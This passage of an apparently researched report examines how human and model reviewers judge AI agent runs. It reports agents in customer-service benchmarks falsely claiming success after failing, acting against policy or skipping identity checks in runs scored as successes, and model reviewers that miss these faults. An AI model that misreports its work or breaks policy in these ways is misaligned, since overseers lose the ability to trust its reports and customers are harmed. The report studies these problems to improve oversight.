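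Users give all these approvals before they know the outcome of the run, but the products are changing. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and users no longer have to approve each action. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents now work through long tasks in this mode and give engineers finished code changes to review. People who used to judge separate steps before knowing the result will increasingly judge whole runs after seeing the result. Outcome bias can then affect many more of their decisions, even if the automatic check catches more dangerous commands than they did.

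### Experiments that change the outcome or the label

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no experiment that directly tested human reviewers by showing them the same agent run and varying only its reported outcome. The searches did not cover medical databases or news reports, so one may exist. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) finds that knowing the outcome changes judgments, but its judges are language models.

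The closest human study used a much simpler kind of automation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of pictures. In each of 40 later trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid.

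Wrong recommendations reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. Yang and colleagues interpret this as people being more forgiving of an error that did no harm, as outcome bias would predict. But participants could also have resented the aid for misleading them. They had only two pictures to choose from, so anyone who answered wrongly after a wrong recommendation had followed it, while anyone who answered correctly had rejected it. Being misled is a reason to resent the aid that doesn't depend on the result alone.

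To rule this out, an experimenter would have to hold the participant's choice fixed and vary the outcome at random. The task also differs greatly from approving an agent's run because the aid showed only "left" or "right", so participants had no process to examine. They could tell that a recommendation was wrong, but not whether it came from a careless process.

Yang and colleagues also found that the aid's errors changed trust more than its correct recommendations did. This is not a bias in itself, because an error by a mostly reliable aid is more informative than another success. The difference in how harmful and harmless errors affected trust is more likely to reflect bias, since the aid was equally wrong in both cases.

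A recent experiment with teachers comes closer to the right design, although it varied the stated source of the grade they checked and not its outcome. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw the same student work with the same deliberately wrong grade, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The researchers told some teachers that a fellow teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had. When the grade was too generous, teachers corrected it about equally often in both groups. When it was too harsh, they corrected it less often if they believed the grade came from AI.

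Because only the label differed, this is much clearer evidence about automation bias than a high approval rate would be. It also shows that trust in AI can depend on whether the AI is too strict or too lenient. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. If approvers do the same, they might correct an agent that refuses too many refunds less than one that pays too many, even when the mistakes are equally serious.

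Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh grade from AI. As in the programming study, familiarity with technology was no protection. The teachers judged a grade without learning what happened to the student afterward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a good result would have made them more lenient about how someone had reached it.

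## What successful agent runs hide, and what automated reviewers miss

An approver who judges agent runs by their results will miss flaws in the successful ones, so the harm from outcome bias depends on how many successful runs are flawed. The best figures on this come from simulated customer service, where researchers can compare the final state of a database with the correct one and then search the trace for broken rules. Benchmarks produce more traces than people can read, so language models do much of the searching. Those models also make mistakes, and some of their mistakes look like outcome bias but aren't.

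### Rule violations in successful runs

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models as agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. In the retail part, customers cancel, return or exchange orders. In the airline part, they book, change or cancel flights. The benchmark counts a run as a success mainly if the database ends up in the right state. Cao and colleagues kept that verdict but disqualified a successful run unless it also passed six checks:

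- the agent's actions followed the policy;
- what it told the customer about the policy was true;
- it had really done what it claimed to have done;
- it reported prices, dates and other data correctly;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

GPT-5 did the checking. It received the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript of each run.

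| Agent and domain | Successful runs | Successful runs that passed all six checks | Share of successes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Disqualifying these runs put Mistral behind Kimi in retail, though Mistral had done better on results alone. The models also proved much less dependable. Each agent attempted every task four times, and GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts for 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation for only 24%. That was the best figure for any model in either domain.

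Cao and colleagues call all the disqualified runs corrupt successes, but many of them differ from the refund with the missing eligibility check. Only 24% to 35% of the violations in successful airline runs, depending on the model, were actions that broke the policy. Most of the others were false statements to the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund calculation. In retail, GPT-5 took an action against the policy in about 9% of all its runs. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, they would make up at most about 12% of its successes, well below the 27% in the table. False statements can still do harm, since a customer who is wrongly told that a ticket is non-refundable may never ask for the money.

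GPT-5 also checked its own runs and came out best, so its result may be biased. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms were rare. But reading flagged runs can't reveal the violations that GPT-5 missed. If it was lenient towards its own work, its true violation rate is higher than 27%.

Some runs counted as successes by accident. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change.

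A stricter count gives an even higher rate. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its traces against them. They tried it on τ²-bench, which succeeds τ-bench and adds telecom support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got a perfect score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

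Many of these violations were minor. The instructions prohibited writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, but Claude did so 449 times across 140 runs, including failed ones. In the same runs, it did arithmetic without the required calculator 11 times and made subjective comments seven times. In one perfect-score run, a customer had seven flight reservations and wanted to cancel the two that clashed with others. Claude cancelled the right two, but remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense" and didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. The second lookup was a step in a plan AgentPex had generated for the task, so Claude may not have broken any instruction by skipping it.

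Other violations were more serious. In seven instances, the model o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity. Like the skipped eligibility check, this does no visible harm as long as the customer is genuine. The 83% figure includes both such lapses and chatty remarks, so it is a poor measure of how often an approver would be wrong to accept a successful run. To measure its own rate, a company first has to decide which rules matter.

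### When the agent only claims to have succeeded

In a false success, unlike a corrupt one, the result is wrong, but the agent reports the task as done. For example, a refund agent might tell the customer that the money is on its way without having issued the payment.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of success in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed success. In 753, it admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a human, and the rest were unclear. A person checked 200 of the classifications and agreed with 91.5% of them.

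| Domain | Failed runs | Share of failures in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |

The earlier example of weak and strong agents assumed that both report success after half of their failures, which is close to the airline and retail rates. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of all such claims would be false in airline and retail combined, and 0.4% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can check the state of things independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them early. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one domain of that kind.

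Models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen often explained in its reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. An explanation in the trace is therefore not a safe substitute for a tool result confirming that the action worked.

Advani found the same problem on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents handle email, payments and other personal apps and then record whether they succeeded. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents had recorded success in 1,425 (76%). The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out agent designs that always record success, so the rate applies only to agents that sometimes record failure.

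### Catching faults that the reply doesn't show

Many companies use a language model as a first reviewer, often showing it only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. To measure what such a reviewer misses, a researcher has to know for certain which runs are faulty. Mohammadi achieved this with the simulated refund desk by constructing the runs instead of collecting them:

1. A script handles a request correctly from start to finish, which gives a clean run.
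2. A program changes one step, for instance by removing the eligibility check, and replays the run so that the later tool results are genuine.
3. A language model reviews the faulty run and says whether it sees a fault.
4. The same model reviews the clean run from which the faulty one was made.

The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds left the reply to the customer unchanged: skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount, looking up the policy for an invented product, and fetching the order again instead of the policy.

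The main reviewer was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, a small model that runs on a single workstation. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four faults. That looks like a mediocre but useful detector. Yet the request and reply were identical to those of the clean run, so there was nothing in them to detect, and the reviewer flagged the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends a different measure:

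```
paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged
                        - share of the same runs flagged without the fault
```

It was zero for all four faults. The apparent catch rate came from the reviewer's tendency to flag certain kinds of request, even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly refused a refund because the return period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. A program can only remove the eligibility check from a run that ends in a refund, so all the skipped checks were in the kinds of request that the reviewer tended to flag anyway.

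Mohammadi then showed the same model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's runs were faulty, about 40% of the model's flags would be false alarms.

The step-checking reviewer had both more information and a better instruction. Mohammadi separated the two in a later run, with these results for the faults that left the reply unchanged:

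| What the reviewer saw | Asked to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped a reviewer that could not see the agent's steps. A reviewer that could see them flagged every skipped eligibility check and every wrong amount, even when its task was to judge the reply. The instruction to check each step helped it catch less obvious faults, such as fetching the order twice, which it flagged in only 6 of 50 runs without that instruction.

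The rerun also shows why raw catch rates are misleading. With a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reviewer that saw only the reply flagged 20% to 26% of the faults instead of 34% to 76%, but it could not tell faulty runs from sound ones with either version. A model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a catch rate of 99% even though it could not tell them apart either.

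In another kind of faulty run, the agent followed the procedure but ended its reply with an invented claim, for instance that it had also cancelled a subscription. The step-checking reviewer missed most of these. It caught one of the four invented claims all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

Constructed faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi let the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 runs, and automatic checks found a fault in 13, always because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking reviewer flagged six of those 13 and four of the other 47. The reviewer that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. The share of runs flagged was therefore higher among faulty runs than among the others by 38 percentage points for the step-checking reviewer and 46 for the reply-only reviewer. With so few faulty runs,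 the difference between the reviewers means little, but these results don't suggest that the perfect score on constructed faults carries over to natural ones. Stopping early usually changes the reply, so a reviewer that saw only the reply had some chance of noticing this kind of fault.

### Failed runs that model reviewers accept

A model reviewer can still misjudge a run when it sees the agent's steps. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several ways of judging 2,160 airline and retail runs from τ²-bench. Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the end state with the correct answer. The model reviewer, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls, but not the policy or the correct answer.

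Native scoring marked 1,007 runs as failures, but the model reviewer passed 929 of them (92.3%). When the reviewer judged a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. A company with no correct answers to compare with can easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

The end state was wrong in these runs, so they were missed failures rather than corrupt successes. Native scoring also makes mistakes, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, without seeing any automated verdict. When these runs were weighted to represent the full set, native scoring matched their labels on 82% of runs and the model reviewer on 58%. The reviewer wrongly passed about 40% of all runs and wrongly failed about 2%.

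In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one typical case, it cancelled a flight reservation against policy, and the conversation ended politely. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 runs, and still did when Im added the full policy to its prompt.

A stronger reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But the policy also made it reject a great deal of good work:

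| Information given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Rejected, of 53 runs with a wrong decision about changing data | Rejected, of 55 fully correct runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 34 (64%) | 11 (20%) | 44 points |
| With the policy | 51 (96%) | 40 (73%) | 23 points |

The gap is only roughly comparable to paired discrimination, because the good and bad runs here are different runs, but it shows the same problem. The reviewer with the policy caught almost every bad run but was worse at telling bad runs from good ones, so an approver who received its verdicts would soon learn to ignore them.

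None of the automated methods judged policy compliance better than a rule that called every run compliant. People found it hard to judge too. Im and the colleague agreed on only 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after clarifying their criteria. So part of the difficulty comes from the policies, which leave room for disagreement about what counts as a violation.

Im's program caught all 11 cases of forbidden changes with a simple rule and no model. The rule compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether one had occurred, so it only works if someone has specified in advance which requests should lead to a change. It also missed 25 runs in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

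Limited information can also make a reviewer too strict. Im tested checks by a model before the agent changed any data, and found that they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one retail run, the checking model kept rejecting a legitimate order change because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a tool result, and the software had passed only the first 800 characters to the checking model.

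Advani's study suggests that model reviewers accept failed runs partly because of the agent's final message. Advani measured how often reviewers rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of 28 combinations of model and prompt reached 64%. That reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 58% when it read the whole run and 64% when Advani removed the agent's final message. It scored 63% when Advani instead gave it the full task specification, which the agent had not seen.

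The reviewers did even worse when comparing two kinds of failure. They rated a false success as more suspicious than an honest failure only 18% to 30% of the time, so an agent that admitted failure was usually rated as more suspicious than one that falsely claimed to have finished. If a company has people check the runs with the highest suspicion scores first, they will tend to see the honest failures before the false successes.

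When each method could send 10% of runs to a human, a simple classifier based on word counts caught 72% of the false successes, while the best model reviewer caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and the classifier lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline runs and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse.

### Blindness and bias in model reviewers

None of these results shows that model reviewers have outcome bias. As with human approvers, missing a flaw is different from excusing it, and a reviewer that believes a false claim of success is mistaken about the outcome. A test for the bias would have to keep the flawed steps the same and vary only the outcome.

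Mohammadi's test set happens to contain something close to this. In 25 of the 50 runs with a skipped eligibility check, the customer received the correct refund. In the other 25, the agent refunded too much because it ignored a restocking fee. The reviewer that checked each step flagged every run in both groups, so the correct refund did not make it overlook the missing check. That is mildly encouraging, but the reviewer had a written procedure and only had to say whether there was a fault. A reviewer could flag all 50 runs and still consider the fault trivial when the refund was correct. The 100% catch rate also means that the test could not show a difference in detection between the two groups.

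In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) test model reviewers for a similar problem called "fallacy oversight", in which a reviewer ignores broken reasoning because the final answer is right. For example, a reviewer might accept the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The researchers take two correct answers, one explained better than the other, and break the reasoning in the better one. A good reviewer should then prefer the other answer.

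If the reviewer doesn't switch, it may have missed the broken reasoning, or it may have detected it but not penalized it. The test can't distinguish between these because the answer stays correct throughout. Adding a version with the same broken reasoning and a wrong answer would help, although the wrong answer may also make the reviewer look harder for the mistake.

Besides *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, two studies give more direct evidence that knowing a result changes models' judgments of earlier events. Almeida and colleagues (2024) used the language models of the time to repeat a psychological study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the models showed much larger effects than people did. Those models are several generations old, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

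According to Nakayashiki's summary, the more recent study, by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), found that models' medical judgments shift in a way that suggests hindsight when they see a patient's complete timeline. Part of that shift may be reasonable, since later events can reveal what was already wrong with the patient. The same problem arose with the nurses who judged the risk of a fall after learning that the patient had fallen. Neither study concerns the approval of agent runs.

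Earlier verdicts can also influence model reviewers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* that models approved borderline refund and insurance requests about 30 to 55 percentage points more often when near-identical past cases carried the label "approve" instead of "deny". Those labels record decisions, not outcomes. But if a person approved a past case only because it happened to end well, a model that consults the record could be just as lenient in a similar case without knowing how the first one ended.

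### Lessons that agents draw from luck

Some agents save short lessons from finished runs and read them before starting new ones. If an agent writes a lesson about a run that failed because of bad luck, it may learn to avoid a good method. Nakayashiki tested this in October 2026 with 11 current models and 256 invented tasks, such as making a backup or exporting sales records.

Each task offered two tools that cost the same. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other only 50% to 70%. The experiment then had three steps:

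1. A scripted agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the experimenter assigned a success or a temporary failure.
2. A model read that run and wrote a lesson from it.
3. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory note, and chose a tool for the next run.

The note was either the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. The log stayed the same, so the better tool remained the better choice whatever had just happened. Averaged over the 11 models, the share of runs in which the model chose the worse tool was:

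| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

After an unlucky failure, the lesson led models to abandon the better tool in about one run in nine, although it contained nothing that wasn't already in the log and the result. The failure alone didn't have this effect, as the last column shows. The lesson alone didn't either, since models that read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

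Some of these switches may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and there the lesson raised the share of wrong choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the increase was 18 points. Without the note, the better tool might still have been broken, so the 4-point increase is the safer estimate of how often luck misled the models.

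The switch seems to have come from a misapplied lesson. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. That is sensible advice for the middle of a run, but in the next session the model used it as a reason to start with the worse tool. After a similar failure, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one failure in eight runs was to be expected and that this one did not show the choice had been wrong.

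The second row of the table matters more for approval because it describes a poor choice that happened to work. Nakayashiki found no comparable effect in that case. The estimated increase was 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out an average effect as large as 10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception. It chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks after reading a lesson from a lucky success, and in none after reading an irrelevant note.

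This is only partly reassuring. The models could read a long log that plainly favoured the other tool, and an agent relying on memory alone might do worse. They also had to choose a tool, which is easier than deciding how much blame a lucky but careless run deserves. A person can judge a past decision too leniently and still make the right choice next time.

The instructions for writing lessons may help explain the difference between good and bad luck. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. The failure instruction tells the model to consider why the run failed and how to prevent that next time, which presumes that the agent could have done something better.

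Nakayashiki tried two changes. One added a three-sentence note to the existing instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence about it, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the share of wrong choices after an unlucky failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same neutral instruction after every run and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. That lowered the share to 3.1%, though we can't tell whether the neutral wording or the invitation had the larger effect.

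The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Original instructions | With the added note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
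| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three models never chose the worse tool in any of these conditions. Neither change made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4. The added note was enough for Gemini 3.8 Flash but did little for Kimi K3, which responded to the neutral instruction instead. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or applied them less carefully.

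Every failure in the experiment was temporary and was not evidence of a problem with the tool. In practice, a failure sometimes means that a tool has broken or changed. Nakayashiki did not test whether a model would still detect such failures if it had learned to discount single failures or could report that nothing needs to change.

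## Debiasing by instruction, warning and reflection

The remedies for outcome and hindsight bias that are easiest to adopt try to change how approvers use the trace, report and result without changing what they are shown. A company can add a sentence or a question to its review form without rebuilding any software. A short note about judging decisions by the information available beforehand kept some language models from drawing the wrong lesson from bad luck but barely affected others. Researchers have tested similar notes on people since the 1970s, along with written exercises and rewards for careful work. In the trials where people judged someone else's decision, the decision had usually turned out badly, so the bias made them too harsh. After a successful agent run, the bias makes approvers too lenient, so a remedy has to make them stricter.

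### Telling people to disregard the outcome

Courts often depend on this remedy. In a negligence case, jurors know that an accident happened but must decide whether a precaution would have seemed worthwhile beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well 76 Stanford students could do this after listening to a half-hour recording illustrated with slides. In it, a city has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay someone to operate it in winter, when the river is usually frozen. If ice or loose boats dam the river under the bridge, an operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring an operator makes sense if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year.

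One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to have an operator. Two other groups each heard the same evidence at a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. At both trials, the judge told jurors to estimate the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision. At one trial, the judge also asked jurors to consider how events could have turned out differently before they heard the evidence. At the end of that trial, the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened.

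| What participants heard | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial after a flood, with the extra warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most jurors condemned a choice that three-quarters of the people at the planning meeting would have made. Even with the judge's ordinary instruction, the gap between the meeting and the trial was 34 percentage points. The instruction may still have helped a little, since there was no trial without it for comparison. The extra warning made practically no difference, but a moderate effect could easily have been missed in groups this small, and the figures are compatible with a true reduction of nearly 30 points.

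Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that jurors may have missed or ignored the warning. They may instead have thought of no alternatives, because the judge encouraged them to imagine some but nobody made them name one. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier researchers had urged people to try harder, made the task more relevant to them, rewarded unbiased answers and told them about the bias, all without reducing it. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, describes a similar failure in patent law. Mock jurors had to decide whether an invention would have been obvious at the time. Instructing them not to consider the inventor's solution did not reduce their hindsight bias.

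For an approver, this remedy would be a line on the review form such as "Judge how the agent worked, and disregard whether the run succeeded." These trials give little reason to expect that such a line would help much.

### Stronger wording and earlier warnings

The wording of a warning can matter. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson, Emby and Watt, 2002) compared instructions for people judging an auditor accused of negligence. The mildest instruction defined hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors' evaluations of auditors. It was "only weakly effective", though according to Conklin it didn't reduce the bias at all.

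A stronger version added that jurors had information the auditor could not have had, such as news of a deepening recession, and that using it would be "inappropriate and unfair". This significantly reduced the effect of the outcome, as did an instruction that stressed how serious the evaluation was.

People who read the mild warning learn that a bias exists, but not which information to ignore or why. Most participants in the bypass replication thought that outcomes should count, so such people might take a warning about outcome bias as advice against good practice. The stronger wording gives them a reason to change their minds, but it would probably not remove the bias, because even the participants who rejected the use of outcomes rated successful decisions higher.

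The stronger wording, adapted for the refund agent, might be: "You know that this order was eligible. The agent paid without checking, so it had no evidence of this. Giving it credit for the correct refund would be a mistake, because the same steps would have refunded an ineligible order."

Clarkson, Emby and Watt tried to make people less harsh after a bad outcome, and their wording may not work as well for making people less lenient after a good one. Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, proposes that jurors blame auditors more after a bad outcome because they treat their own bad feelings about it as information about the auditor. If that is right, getting people to distrust those feelings may be part of the remedy. An approver looking at a finished job is more likely to feel relieved or pleased, and may see less reason to distrust that reaction.

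Conklin argues that warnings usually fail because people read them after the facts of the case, when the bias has already taken hold. To test this, Conklin recruited 132 people online and gave each person one of two short cases. In one, a student staged a burglary as a prank and a roommate's grandfather had a heart attack. In the other, people who had attended a political rally killed two politicians the next day. Half the participants read a warning before the case. It said that people tend to overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened, and included an instruction to read the facts as if they didn't know the outcome.

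Without the warning, participants put the likelihood that the defendant's behavior would lead to injury at 56.0% on average, compared with 41.9% with the warning. If the warning had no effect, a difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time. For the rally case alone, that probability is about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody judged the cases without knowing how they ended. If people who didn't know the endings would have said 50%, the warning made readers overcorrect. The warning also told readers which way they tend to err, so some may have just named a lower number. It is unclear whether the timing of the warning made the difference, because Kamin and Rachlinski's judge also gave part of the warning before the evidence, although those jurors had already heard about the flood.

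Approvers would need a different warning, one explaining that hindsight bias makes risks look too small after a run has ended well. A warning that merely led them to lower their risk estimates would make the bias worse. On Conklin's theory, approvers should see the explanation before they open the run.

### Warnings about mistakes by AI

A company can also warn approvers about the agent instead of about their own judgment. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples, and the right diagnosis depended on which of two cell colors was more common. For the first 60 samples, most participants received advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. They then classified another 25 on their own.

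In the first experiment, 64 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the one that emphasized errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice and from repeating the AI's errors once they were working alone. An earlier study that Vicente and Matute cited found no difference between the two descriptions, though either one made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations.

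In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced the errors that people carried over into their own work. In the third, with 243 people, those who read such a warning and had the AI's help still made more errors than those who classified the samples without any help.

These experiments tested wrong advice from AI, not lucky successes. Anyone who looked carefully at a sample could see that the AI's diagnosis was wrong, so a warning that prompted a closer look could help. When an agent skips an eligibility check but the order qualifies anyway, the refund is correct and there is no wrong answer to find. A warning such as "this agent breaks a rule in one run out of five" might get approvers to search the trace and find the missing check, but it doesn't help them decide how much the missing check matters once they know that the order qualified.

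### Explaining how things could have gone otherwise

The remedy with the best record is to have people explain how a different result could have come about. According to Roese and Vohs, people who know a result tend to settle on the first explanation that fits it and stop looking. Explaining a different result should bring other causes to mind and make the known result seem less inevitable.

In 1977, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff tried to reduce hindsight bias in people who read about scientific experiments. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) recounts that people who knew the results found them less surprising and more likely to replicate than people who considered the same results hypothetically. When those who knew the results had to explain how the opposite could have happened, the bias shrank but did not disappear. A 2021 replication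 with 608 participants found an average d of 0.40, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists it as successful. The replication repeated an experiment that demonstrated the bias, so it adds no support for asking people to explain the opposite result.

Hal Arkes and colleagues tested a way to reduce hindsight bias in neuropsychologists in 1988 (Roese and Vohs call the participants physicians). The participants read about a patient's symptoms, considered competing diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than those who gave no reasons, though they still showed some.

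Having to state the reasons may distinguish this trial from Kamin and Rachlinski's, in which jurors could agree to imagine alternatives and then not do it. Writing alone is unlikely to be enough. The Rotterdam supervisors wrote comments without being asked to explain how the case might have ended differently, and their marks did not change.

The evidence from legal settings is mixed. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997) tested more than one debiasing method on judges against a no-outcome control. With one method, judges who knew about a bad outcome rated the auditor about as favorably as judges who had read no outcome. Later authors disagree about whether that method was considering alternatives. Roese and Vohs count the study as support for considering alternatives, but Conklin reports that it made no difference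 to the judges. Conklin also describes a study in which mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes showed less hindsight bias.

Munnich and colleagues set out to show that reading a result, with or without an explanation, biases people toward it. In two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, they found little bias in either case. They suspect this is because all the participants had first explained how each study could have turned out differently. No comparison group skipped this exercise, so their suspicion is untested.

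### Why two alternatives are better than ten

Asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently can increase hindsight bias. In the second experiment of *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. One group read no ending, and the others read that one side had won. Some of those who knew the winner then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. All the students estimated how likely the victory had been.

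| Group | Average probability of the victory |
|---|---|
| Read no ending | 48% |
| Knew the winner, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the winner, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the winner, had to list ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to list ten alternatives managed about nine and found the task much harder than students who had to list two. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended any other way. Two of the same researchers found support for this explanation in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), in which people listed 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

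The table is stronger evidence against asking for ten alternatives than for asking for two. Asking for two narrowed the gap with the no-ending group from 10 points to 6, but with about 20 students per group, that reduction could easily be due to chance. Roese and Vohs still recommend stopping at two or three alternatives.

It also helps if people can easily picture the alternatives. In a 2004 study that Munnich and colleagues summarize, participants predicted which team would win a basketball division. Considering another strong team as the winner reduced their bias toward their first prediction more than considering a weak team did, but only among people who enjoy thinking hard. An approver should therefore look for an ordinary way in which a run could have failed, such as an expired return period, before considering unusual ones.

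### The exercise after a successful run

For a known success, the opposite result is harm. A review form could ask:

> Name two specific ways this run could have caused harm. For each, write what would have had to be different and which step in the trace protected against it. If no step did, write "none".

An approver who reviews the refund agent's run might fill it in like this:

| What could have been different | Harm | Step that protected against it |
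|---|---|---|
| The return period had expired | The company pays $80 it does not owe | None |
| The customer was not the person who placed the order | The money goes to a stranger | The agent verified the customer |

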